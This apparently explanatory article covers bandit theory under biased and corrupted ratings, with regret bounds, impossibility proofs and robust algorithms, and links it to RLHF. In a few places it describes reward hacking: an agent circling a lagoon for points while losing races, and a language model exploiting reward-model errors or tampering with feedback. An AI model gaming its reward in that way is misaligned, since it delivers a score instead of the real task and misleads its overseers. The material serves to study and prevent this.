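# Learning from biased and drifting ratings: reward misspecification and regret in bandit problems

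## Ratings, true reward and regret

Many machine-learning systems learn what to do from ratings. A news site counts clicks, a shop collects stars, and a company that trains a chatbot pays people to pick the better of two answers. The system then adjusts its behaviour to earn higher ratings. Usually the ratings stand in for something else the designers care about, such as whether the chatbot's answer was correct. That quantity is called the true reward, and training a system on a signal that differs from it is called reward misspecification.

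*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses the well-known example of an agent in a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it collected a high score while losing every race. Its designers wanted it to race well, but the points did not measure how well it raced.

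The regret caused by a mismatch between ratings and true reward depends on the size of the mismatch, whether it ever stops, and which options it favours. Bandit problems are the simplest setting in which one can calculate this regret exactly.

### The bandit problem

The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out at different rates. Slivkins (2019) sets out the basic version in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. There are K options, or arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from that arm's fixed distribution. The learner sees only the reward from the arm it picked, so it has to try arms that may turn out to be bad in order to find a good one.

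Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, and μ\* for the highest mean among the arms. The gap of an arm is Δ(a) = μ\* − μ(a). Regret after T rounds is the reward that always playing the best arm would have earned on average, minus the mean rewards of the arms the learner actually chose:

R(T) = μ\*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Every time the learner plays an arm, then, it adds that arm's gap to its regret.

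The most important thing about regret is how it grows with T. With two arms and a gap of 0.1 between them, a learner stuck on the worse arm has linear regret, losing 1,000 over ten thousand rounds and 100,000 over a million. Ignoring constants, regret of order √(KT) is about 141 and 1,414 over the same two horizons, and regret of order log(T)/Δ is about 92 and 138. Square-root and logarithmic regret are both sublinear, so the average loss per round falls towards zero and the learner has in effect found the best arm, which a learner with linear regret never does.

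Good algorithms achieve both sublinear rates at once. The logarithmic rate holds for any fixed set of arms, but its constant grows without bound as the gap shrinks. The square-root rate holds whatever the gaps are, and Slivkins proves that no algorithm can beat it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The hard instances have a gap of roughly √(K/T), which is barely large enough to detect in T rounds.

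### Elimination and upper confidence bounds

The obvious method is to try each arm a preset number of times and then commit to the one with the best average. Its regret grows as T^(2/3) (up to logarithmic factors), which is worse than √T, because the number of tries doesn't depend on the early rewards. Two better methods use a confidence radius. After n plays of an arm, its average reward almost certainly lies within this radius, √(2 log(T)/n), of its true mean.

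Successive elimination plays all surviving arms in turn. After each pass, it computes an interval extending one confidence radius to either side of each arm's average, and permanently drops any arm whose whole interval lies below another arm's. An arm with gap Δ can survive only until the radii shrink below about the size of the gap, which takes on the order of log(T)/Δ² plays of that arm. Each of those plays adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes about log(T)/Δ in total.

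The upper-confidence-bound method (UCB) never drops an arm. It plays each arm once, then always plays the arm with the highest upper bound, which is the arm's average plus its confidence radius. An arm can have a high upper bound because it has done well or because the learner has hardly tried it, and either is a reason to play it. If UCB picks a worse arm, that arm's upper bound must be at least as high as the best arm's, which is at least μ\*. But the worse arm's upper bound is at most its own mean plus two radii, so its gap is at most two radii. This means the learner has played it at most about 8 log(T)/Δ² times.

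Both arguments assume that the average of what the learner sees settles on μ(a). With ratings, it may not.

### Shift and noise

One can split the rating of arm a in round t into three parts:

rating = μ(a) + shift + noise

Noise is the part of a rating's error that varies from one rating to the next and averages zero, such as the effect of a rater's mood. Over n ratings, the error from noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Shift is the systematic part, the difference between the expected rating and the true reward. Averaging doesn't reduce it, so more data only makes a learner more certain of the wrong number. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that ordinary reinforcement learning copes with a noisy reward signal but that the problem is harder when the observed reward is a biased estimate of the true one. The shift can also be large. In all of their examples, the agent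 can see a high reward where the true reward is little or nothing.

Suppose two arms have true means of 0.6 and 0.5, and raters overrate the second by 0.2, so the mean ratings are 0.6 and 0.7. UCB's guarantee applies to the ratings, so it plays the first arm a logarithmic number of times and the second arm in all other rounds. It loses 0.1 of true reward each time it plays the second arm, and these losses continue indefinitely. A better bandit algorithm would not help, because it would only settle on the second arm sooner.

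With a shift of +0.05 on the second arm, the mean ratings are 0.6 and 0.55. The first arm is still rated higher, so the learner ends up choosing it, but the observed gap has halved. The number of samples needed to tell two arms apart grows as one over the gap squared (Slivkins proves that no procedure can avoid this), so the learner needs about four times as many. Each extra play of the second arm still loses the full 0.1 in true reward, so the regret from learning also rises about fourfold. If the true gap were also 0.05, the regret would only about double, because each play of the second arm would lose half as much.

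| Shift on arm 1 | Shift on arm 2 | Mean ratings | Samples needed, relative to no shift | Long-run true loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60, 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.05 | 0.60, 0.55 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.10 | 0.60, 0.60 | no number suffices | up to 0.1 |
| 0 | +0.20 | 0.60, 0.70 | 1, but for the wrong order | 0.1 |
| +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.80, 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| +0.20 | 0 | 0.80, 0.50 | about 1/9 | 0 |

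A shift common to all arms doesn't affect the algorithm's choices, because it raises every average and confidence bound by the same amount and the algorithm only compares arms with each other. This assumes that ratings can rise without reaching the top of the scale. If generous raters push everything up against five stars, the differences shrink. A shift in favour of the best arm even speeds up learning. The harm a bias does therefore depends on how much the shifts of two arms differ relative to the gap between the arms, and much less on the size of the bias itself.

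### Four kinds of shift

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies shifts whose total size is limited. Motivated by click fraud and fake reviews, it lets an adversary alter the rewards, but the largest change to any arm in each round, summed over all rounds, may not exceed a corruption budget C. If C is small compared with T, most of the ratings are honest and a careful learner can recover from the rest. But bad ratings in roughly the first log(T) rounds can be enough to make a careless elimination algorithm drop the best arm permanently.

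Permanent shifts have no such cap. In the example above, the raters add 0.2 in every round, so C is 0.2T and grows as long as the learner runs. Occasional corruption can have the same effect. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) consider an adversary who can tamper with each round independently with probability η. To the learner, this looks like a bandit problem whose means have all moved by up to η, and the regret bound contains a term ηT, which is linear in T.

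A shift can also depend on history, including the learner's own choices. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models a hiring committee whose members favour people like themselves and which every new hire joins. Each group of candidates has a fixed true value, and its mean rating is that value multiplied by a factor that rises with the group's share of past hires. A group that gets an early lead in hires therefore receives higher and higher ratings, and the paper proves that UCB can suffer linear regret as a result. Herding, where raters follow earlier ratings, is another shift that depends on history.

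Finally, a shift may drift over time regardless of what the learner does, for instance because raters tire or become stricter. Bandit theory has long studied changing rewards, and Slivkins lists the usual restrictions, which cap the change per round, the number of changes, or the total change. In those models the true rewards change and the learner should track them, but it would be a mistake to track changes that occur only in the ratings. Drift also weakens the rule that a shift common to all arms is harmless. Suppose raters add 0.2 to every rating in the first half of the rounds and nothing in the second. A learner that tried the second arm mostly early and the first arm mostly late would see averages near 0.7 for the second arm and 0.6 for the first, which reverses their true order. Strictly alternating between the arms, as elimination does, guards against most of this error.

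### Two ways to count regret

When ratings differ from true reward, regret can be measured in either, and papers vary in which regret they bound. Lykouris and colleagues use the rewards after corruption, while Gupta and colleagues, Faw and colleagues, and Everitt and colleagues use the true means. In the example with the +0.2 shift, the two regrets rank learners in opposite orders. Always playing the second arm gives no regret in ratings but a regret of 0.1 per round in true reward, and always playing the first arm gives the reverse.

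Gupta and colleagues describe a starker case. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but in each round an adversary swaps the two rewards with probability one half, so the arms look identical to the learner. In the altered rewards, a learner that picks at random earns about half a point per round, as does each arm, so its regret is close to zero. In true reward, it earns half a point per round less than the better arm. This loss doesn't show up in the altered rewards because the learner's gains over that arm in swapped rounds cancel its losses in unswapped ones. Some algorithms for adversarial bandits (which assume nothing about where rewards come from) guarantee √T regret at any level of corruption, and in this case they do so through this cancellation.

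Regret can be measured with the original losses or with the corrupted ones. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, recommends the corrupted losses if the corruption changes the outcome itself, and the original losses if it changes only what the learner observes. Biased ratings are the second case, because a flattering rating does not make an answer more correct. Ito also shows that the two measures of regret differ by at most 2C, where C is the corruption budget. The choice hardly matters when the budget is small. But under a permanent shift, 2C grows in proportion to T, so a bound on regret in ratings gives no useful guarantee about true reward.

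### Comparisons and RLHF

Raters often give comparisons instead of scores. Slivkins notes that in web search, a numerical score would be a crude measure of user satisfaction, while comparing two pages of results shows much more reliably which is better. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two arms and observes only which one won.

The standard way to connect such verdicts to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. If two options have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers option 1 is

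P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal rewards give each option a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the better option about 73%. With the example's true means of 0.6 and 0.5, the better arm wins 52.5% of the time, and it takes well over a thousand comparisons to distinguish that from a coin toss. If the raters' verdicts carry the +0.2 shift, the better arm wins 47.5% of the time. The formula uses only differences in reward, so comparisons can identify rewards only relative to one another, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A shift common to both options cancels, but one that favours some options stays in the data and looks just like a preference.

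The most prominent use of comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established the usual procedure at OpenAI with 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The usual objective for this last step subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model, because a language model that moves far enough can exploit the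 reward model's mistakes. RLHF is now part of a longer process, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat the problem as a contextual bandit, in which the best arm depends on the situation. The prompt is the situation, and each possible answer is an arm. Unlike the learner in a simple bandit, the language model trains against a reward model instead of live raters, so a bias that the contractors had for a week keeps shifting the reward until someone refits the reward model on new data.

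Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and researchers, and not human values in general. Their main test also relied on ratings. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest RLHF model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and contractors who had supplied no training data preferred the RLHF models at about the same rate. This is decent evidence that the models had not just learned the quirks of the people who trained them, though it cannot rule out a bias that both groups share.

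## Proofs that ratings alone do not determine the true reward

Collecting more ratings cannot reveal a bias that all raters share. The proof uses two possible worlds with different true rewards but identical ratings. A learner cannot tell which world it is in, so any behavior that succeeds in one fails in the other.

### Two worlds with the same ratings

Suppose there are two arms, and raters may overrate or underrate each by up to e. In world A, the true means are 0.5 + e and 0.5 − e, and the raters underrate the first arm by e and overrate the second by e. World B is the same with the two arms swapped. In both worlds, every rating is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whichever arm the learner plays.

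A learner picks its arms on the basis of past ratings, perhaps with some randomness of its own. The ratings have the same distribution in both worlds, so it plays the first arm the same number of times on average in both. Call that number N₁, and let N₂ = T − N₁ be the average number of plays of the second arm. The gap is 2e, so the learner's regret is 2e·N₂ in world A and 2e·N₁ in world B. Adding the two gives

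R(A) + R(B) = 2e(N₁ + N₂) = 2eT

At least one of the two regrets is therefore eT or more. With e = 0.05, that means a regret of at least 500 over ten thousand rounds and 50,000 over a million, well above the √(KT) rate for unbiased ratings. A learner that picks at random has regret of exactly eT in each world, so the bound cannot be raised for this pair of worlds.

This can happen even when the ratings are not tied. If one arm's mean rating is higher by g, its true mean could be anywhere from 2e − g below the other arm's to 2e + g above it. A rating difference of more than 2e therefore shows which arm is better. With a smaller difference, always playing the higher-rated arm can lose 2e − g per round. The learner can reduce this worst case to e − g²/(4e), the lowest possible, by playing the higher-rated arm in a fraction (2e + g)/(4e) of the rounds. If e and g are both 0.1, the worst case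 falls from 0.1 to 0.075 per round. But the learner then plays the lower-rated arm a quarter of the time, and so loses 0.025 per round if the raters were honest.

This is a worst-case result. The proof shows that such pairs of worlds exist, but it does not estimate how often real raters' errors are large enough, and in the direction needed, to hide the better option.

Hiring more raters does not help either. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, prove this for comparisons by M raters over K rounds. The learner has two actions, and the raters compare the result of its choice with a fixed reference. An ideal rater would prefer the better action to the reference with probability ½ + Δ and the worse one with probability ½. The proof uses two worlds that differ in which action is better, but in both of them all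 M raters answer by flipping a fair coin. Extra raters therefore add no information about which action is better. Averaged over the two worlds, any learner picks the worse action half the time, and its regret, measured in the ideal rater's probabilities, is ΔK/2. If each rater's total deviation from the ideal can grow in proportion to K, no method can guarantee sublinear regret.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

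Everitt and colleagues prove a broader result for agents that move between states, such as a robot going from room to room. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which a corruption function turns into the reward the agent observes. This function may differ from state to state. The agent knows only that its world belongs to some class M. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret in any world in M.

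The theorem is as follows. Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and let M include every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max Reg(M, π′, s₀, t)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. In other words, even the best policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

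Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each world with a second one, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed reward stays the same. For example, a state with a true reward of 0.2 and an observed reward of 0.9 has a true reward of 0.8 in the second world, but its observed reward is still 0.9. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same way, and its total true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t.

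Let H and L be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original world. The policy that earns L is the best one in the mirror world, where it earns t − L. The agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to H + (t − L) − t = H − L, so at least one of them is at least (H − L)/2. H − L is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Choosing the original world to maximize H − L completes the proof. The two-armed example has the same factor of one half, since the worst policy loses 2eT and every policy loses at least eT in one of the worlds.

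Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because if every corruption function is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. Inferring a person's reward and reasoning errors together from behaviour runs into a similar problem. To avoid it, they assume that the designers have made certain states safe from corruption, and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. They reject the alternative assumption that the observed reward is always within some small amount of the true one, because all their examples violate it. That assumption would also leave the eT bound in place.

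This is still not enough for two natural agents. One maximises expected observed reward, while the other maximises expected true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues make the task easy by letting both agents reach any state and stay there, and by making good states common (at least half of the risky states have a true reward of ½ or more). Yet with n risky states, both agents can lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, or 0.9 out of a possible 1 when n is ten. The second agent fails because, for almost any prior beliefs, some observations lead it to settle on one state. Corrupting two states can produce the same observations in a world where that state has the lowest true reward and another has the highest.

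### Feedback from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a faulty sensor inflates the reward there, observations from other states cannot reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues therefore study decoupled feedback, where an agent in one state may receive an evaluation of another. Corruption then depends on where the agent is when it receives the feedback, not on which state the feedback is about.

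They illustrate this with two states whose rewards are each 0 or 1, at most one of which is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), or (0, 0) if the second state is corrupt, or (1, 1) if the first is, so the agent can rule out only (1, 0). With decoupled feedback, the agent observes rewards for both states from each state, and gets (0, 1) both times. Both states would have to be corrupt for this to be wrong, so the true rewards must be (0, 1).

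The agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if each state can be observed either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the observations are wrong, so the majority is right. An agent that maximises expected true reward then has sublinear regret.

Raters can be compared to the states from which an agent receives feedback. A majority vote works if most raters are right about each item, but a bias they all share corrupts every vote in the same way. Everitt and colleagues point out that, without limits on corruption, an agent with decoupled feedback still cannot distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one where all states are consistently corrupt.

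*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) turns the idea into a training method. The agent samples the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, and it receives the feedback before it acts. Tampering therefore comes too late to affect that round's feedback, and later queries about tampering are no more likely to coincide with it. This removes a reason to tamper, but it doesn't correct a supervisor who honestly overrates an action, because the supervisor will also overrate it when asked about it.

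### Random choice among good options

If feedback from elsewhere is not available, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, which means choosing at random among options that look good enough. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Under the same assumptions that defeated the other two agents, and with the best choice of δ, its long-run regret per step is at most

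1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

where |S| is the number of states. Suppose 0.1% of states are corrupt. The best threshold is then about 0.97, and at least 3.2% of all states pass it. Even if every corrupt state passes too, they make up at most about one in 32 of the candidates. The agent therefore earns at least 0.97 per step with a probability of about 0.97, for a regret of about 0.06 per step. This is still linear regret, though far smaller than the other agents'.

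In a small simulation on a grid of 25 tiles, one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and four good tiles were worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, got an average observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. Quantilisation with a threshold of 0.8 got nearly the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77, although individual runs varied widely. With one good tile instead of four, its true reward at that threshold was 0.05. Quantilisation depends on good options greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, which can't be verified from ratings. With the two tied arms above, quantilisation amounts to picking at random and loses eT.

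### Contaminated bandits

So far the shift could apply to every rating. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) studies the case where only some ratings are bad, but those can be arbitrarily bad. Each play of an arm gives a sample from the arm's true distribution with probability 1 − ε and a sample from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε < 1/2. The goal is to find the arm with the highest true median, because a few extreme values can move a mean very far. In the paper's example of a salary survey with answers between zero and a million dollars, contaminating a tenth of the answers could move the mean by roughly $100,000.

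The median moves too, but only so far. If F is an arm's true distribution, their lemma limits the contaminated median to the range between two quantiles of F:

(1 − 2ε) / (2(1 − ε)) and 1 / (2(1 − ε))

With ε = 0.1, contamination can move the median as far as the 44.4th or 55.6th percentile of the honest distribution F. To raise the median as much as possible, an adversary places all the contaminated samples far to the right. The half of all samples below the new median are then all honest. Since honest samples make up only a fraction 1 − ε of the total, the new median is the point where F equals 1/(2(1 − ε)). The same argument in reverse gives the lower limit. An adversary who can choose which samples to replace after seeing their values can move the median further, to the 40th or 60th percentile.

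More data would not undo this movement. Suppose an arm's true distribution is uniform between −1 and 1, and contamination adds enough at both ends to make the observed distribution uniform between −1 − c and 1 + c, where c = ε/(1 − ε). If the true distribution were shifted left or right by up to c, it would still fit inside the observed one, and a different contamination could fill the remaining space. All these true distributions therefore produce the same observed distribution. With ε = 0.1, c is about 0.11, so even unlimited samples can only show that the true median lies between −0.11 and 0.11. Statisticians call such a quantity partially identifiable.

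Let U be the largest such error for an arm. U plays the same role as e in the two-world argument. Altschuler and colleagues define an effective gap, which is the true gap between the best arm and another arm, minus the U of each. If the effective gap is positive, a version of successive elimination that compares medians finds the best arm, and the number of samples it needs grows roughly as the inverse square of the effective gap. If the effective gap is zero or negative, an adversary can give both arms the same observed median, and no algorithm can pick the better arm with probability above one half, even with infinite samples.

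Two uniform arms of the kind above must therefore have medians more than 0.22 apart. At a true gap of 0.3, the effective gap is about 0.08, and the learner needs about 15 times as many samples as it would with honest ratings. Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) find a similar threshold for regret in true reward in *CRIMED*. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and ε = 0.1, logarithmic regret is possible only if the gap exceeds about 0.28. Below that gap, some choice of contamination makes the two arms' observations identical.

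### A working paper on biased contexts

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, applies the two-world method to RLHF with a bias that affects only some prompts, or contexts. A fraction α of contexts are "hard". The two worlds, + and −, have different rewards in the hard contexts and the same rewards elsewhere. In a hard context, a label favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in the + world and ½ − ε in the − world. Labels in the other contexts are coin flips. If γ is the value lost by following the wrong world's best policy, Gaikwad proves that after n queries the worst-case loss is at least

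(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε)

This bound shrinks exponentially with the number of queries, which suggests that enough data might solve the problem. Gaikwad also proposes an oracle that flags the hard contexts, so that the learner would concentrate its queries on them and take a majority vote to decide which world it is in.

Gaikwad's bound is correct but far too weak, and the remedy fails. Suppose two actions have their order reversed in the hard contexts, as in Gaikwad's proposed simulation. In the + world the first action is better, and labels favour it with probability ½ + ε. In the − world the second action is better, but labels favour it with probability only ½ − ε, so they still favour the first with probability ½ + ε. The labels therefore have the same distribution in both worlds. The learner's losses in the two worlds add up to at least γ, so one of them is at least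 γ/2 however many queries the learner makes. With α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 queries, Gaikwad's formula guarantees a loss of only about 0.004γ.

The discrepancy comes from κ, which measures how much one learns from seeing whether a label agreed with the truth. The learner sees only which action the label favoured, and it cannot tell whether the label was right without already knowing which action is better. The majority vote has the same flaw. The flag marks contexts where the labels may be misleading, but the majority in those contexts is the same in both worlds, so the learner still cannot tell whether the labels are misleading.

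Gaikwad mentions "held out adjudicated comparisons" as a way to estimate the size of the bias. With only two possible worlds, a single reliable verdict of this kind on a hard context would reveal which one is real, and the majority vote would be unnecessary.

### Information that breaks the tie

Adjudicated comparisons, Everitt and colleagues' safe states, and any other set of trusted labels work because they show the true reward directly. A small amount of this evidence can be enough. In the first example, with e = 0.05, about 920 honest ratings of either arm are enough to identify the world with 99% confidence, while even a million ordinary ratings would not help. A learner that then commits to the better arm has no further regret if it identified the world correctly.

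Knowing a limit on the size of the shift also helps if the observed difference between arms is more than twice that limit, but the limit must come from outside the ratings. Altschuler and colleagues assume that the learner knows an upper bound on ε, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that without one, it is impossible to construct valid confidence intervals for an arm's true mean.

Knowing a bound on the bias matters even when a learner can also collect unbiased data. In *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025) consider a learner with old data that may be biased, as in a clinical trial that draws on earlier records. They prove an impossibility result for algorithms that try to adapt to the old data without knowing such a bound. Given a bound, their algorithm needs about as many new samples as a standard method when the old data are misleading,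 and far fewer when they are helpful.

Knowing the form of a bias can also be enough to compare arms, even if its size is unknown. Altschuler and colleagues note that if the same contamination affects every arm, the observed medians keep the order of the true ones, apart from possible ties. Knowing the direction of a bias can settle some comparisons too. Suppose raters' only systematic bias favours longer answers. If they still rate the shorter of two answers higher on average, the shorter one is better, however strong the bias.

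## Regret bounds for ratings with a limited total distortion

If the total distortion in the ratings is small, a learner can come close to its usual regret without trusted labels or information about which ratings are false or how many there are. The increase in regret depends on the total distortion and on whether whoever causes it can see what the learner chose.

### The corruption budget

In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the learner starts each round by assigning a probability to each arm. Every arm then generates an honest reward between 0 and 1. An adversary sees these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds, and replaces the rewards with any numbers between 0 and 1. It does this without knowing which arm the learner will draw. The learner then draws an arm and sees only that arm's altered reward.

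The corruption budget C caps the total distortion, measured by taking the largest change to any arm in each round and summing over all rounds. Changing one arm's reward from 1 to 0 uses one unit of the budget, and changing the other arms in the same round uses no more. A budget of 1,000 allows 1,000 completely reversed ratings or 10,000 ratings that are off by 0.1. The standard example is click fraud, where a bot repeatedly makes searches that trigger a competitor's ad and never clicks on it. The proofs don't assume malice, so they also cover honest mistakes of the same total size.

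### How early ratings defeat elimination

Suppose a bandit problem has two arms with true means of 0.6 and 0.5, and runs for T = 1,000,000 rounds. Successive elimination alternates between the arms until their average ratings differ by more than two confidence radii, or 2√(2 log(T)/n) after n plays of each. With undistorted ratings, this takes about 11,000 plays of each arm, for a regret of about 1,100.

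Now suppose an adversary changes every early rating of the first arm to 0 and every early rating of the second to 1. The averages differ by 1, so the learner drops the first arm as soon as n exceeds 8 log(T), which is about 111. The attack ends after 222 rounds, with a total distortion of at most 222. All later ratings are honest, but they can't correct the error because the learner never plays the first arm again. It loses 0.1 per round for the rest of the million rounds, or nearly 100,000. This is about 90 times the regret without the attack, which falsified ratings in only about 0.02% of the rounds.

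### Wider intervals and slower copies

A learner that knows C can protect itself by widening its confidence intervals. False ratings with a total size of C can move an average of n ratings by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to each radius. In the example, this adds 2 to the radius at 111 plays, and the attack fails. However, bad arms survive longer. An arm with gap Δ stays until C/n falls to about Δ, which takes around C/Δ plays at a loss of Δ each. This adds about C per arm, or KC in total, to the usual regret, as *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) proves. The learner incurs this extra regret even if no rating is false.

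Lykouris and colleagues avoid that by running two copies of the elimination algorithm, each with its own ratings. In each round, the slow copy runs with probability 1/C and the fast copy runs otherwise. The adversary can't tell which copy will run, so the slow copy receives only about one unit of corruption on average, and slightly wider confidence intervals protect it. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays one that the slow copy has kept. When the ratings are uncorrupted, the fast copy finds the best arm quickly, and the total regret is only about twice the usual amount.

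For unknown C, the paper uses about log(T) copies and runs copy ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. Whatever C is, some copy is slow enough to be reliable, and its eliminations carry over to all the faster ones. With probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

Σ over worse arms of [K·C·log(KT/δ) + log(T)] · log(KT/δ) / Δ(a)

Here C multiplies the usual 1/Δ because a copy that can withstand C units of corruption runs only about once every C rounds. It needs roughly log(T)/Δ² plays of a bad arm before dropping it. Meanwhile, copies that run more often, and whose estimates the adversary has corrupted, may be playing that arm in almost every round. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the same design to ranked lists, where a user clicks the first attractive item and ignores the rest. The algorithm's regret also grows linearly in C.

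Some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues prove this for algorithms with logarithmic regret on honest ratings. Such an algorithm rarely plays an arm that looks bad, so there must be long stretches in which it hardly plays that arm at all. An adversary can make the best arm look bad until such a stretch begins and then stop, and the algorithm will take a long time to correct its estimate of that arm.

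That proof measures regret in the altered rewards. For regret in the true rewards, the earlier example with randomly swapped rewards gives a lower bound for every algorithm. If the adversary swaps rewards this way for the first C rounds, any learner loses C/2 on average. The two measures of regret differ only by a term of order C, so the upper bound holds for both.

### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues, who count regret in true means, found a way to add C to the usual regret instead of multiplying by it. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm. It works in epochs:

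1. Each epoch starts with an estimate of every arm's gap, taken from the previous epoch. In the first epoch all the estimates are 1.
2. The learner plans λ/(estimated gap)² plays of each arm, where λ is a logarithmic factor. The sum of these numbers is the length of the epoch. In each round the learner draws an arm at random, in proportion to its planned plays.
3. At the end, the learner averages each arm's ratings from this epoch alone. It subtracts a sixteenth of the arm's old gap estimate from each average, and takes the highest result as its benchmark.
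4. An arm's new gap estimate is the benchmark minus the arm's average, or 2^−m after epoch m if that is larger.

An arm with an estimated gap of 0.5 gets 4λ plays, and one with an estimated gap of 0.1 gets 100λ. Estimated gaps stay at about 1 or below, so even the worst-looking arm gets around λ plays in every epoch. The attack on elimination therefore fails. If false ratings make the best arm look terrible in one epoch, it is tried again in the next, when the old ratings no longer count.

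C is additive in the regret bound because the learner draws arms at random. Suppose an epoch has N rounds and c units of corruption. An arm that the learner plays in 5% of the rounds receives only about 5% of the corruption, because the adversary doesn't know when the learner will play it. Its average therefore moves by at most about 2c/N, however rarely the learner plays it. An error of this size matters only for arms whose gap is at most a constant times c/N. The learner may play such an arm up to 4N times in the next epoch, but it loses only about c/N each time, so the arm adds about c to the regret. The total is about Kc over K arms and KC over all epochs.

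Errors also carry over from one epoch to the next, since each new estimate uses the old ones. But their effect on the estimates shrinks eightfold per epoch while the maximum number of plays grows fourfold, so the later losses halve each time and add up to a constant multiple of c. The full bound, with probability 1 − δ, is of order

KC + Σ over worse arms of log(T)·log(K log(T)/δ) / Δ(a)

The table compares these rates, ignoring constants and logarithms, for ten arms over a million rounds. Nine of the arms have a gap of 0.1, so regret cannot exceed 100,000 and any bound above that is uninformative. The last column shows what the bound would be without the factor K.

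| C | Layered elimination | BARBAR | BARBAR's bound without the factor K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | about 90,000 | 1,090 | 190 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | 10,090 | 1,090 |
| 10,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 10,090 |

These figures show how the bounds scale, but they are much too low to use as forecasts. The proof sets λ to 1024·ln(8K·log₂(T)/δ), which is about 12,300 for these ten arms at 99% confidence. The first epoch would then take about 123,000 rounds, with all arms played equally often.

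### Removing the factor K

BARBAR's regret can actually reach KC. Gupta and colleagues give an example where one arm always has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, and the adversary sets the good arm's rating to 0 for one whole epoch. All arms then look equally good, so the learner plays them equally often in the next epoch, which becomes about K times as long as it would otherwise be. Gupta and colleagues left open whether a different algorithm could avoid this.

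In *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, Hu and Chen (2025) fix the length of each epoch in advance so that false ratings can't lengthen it. The arm that did best in the previous epoch gets all the plays left over from the other arms. Their regret is of order C + Σ log²(T)/Δ, plus a term that does not grow with T. This matches the lower bound in its dependence on C, the total distortion.

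Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, had already removed the factor with a different kind of algorithm. Their learner keeps a running estimate of each arm's total loss, where loss is one minus reward. If an arm's total exceeds the best arm's by L after t rounds, the learner plays it with probability about t/L². With honest ratings L is about Δt, so the probability is 1/(Δ²t), and summing over all rounds gives the usual log(T)/Δ² plays. Their proof assumes a single best arm, although their experiments suggest that this isn't necessary. Hu and Chen avoid both this assumption and the optimisation problem that Tsallis-INF solves in each round.

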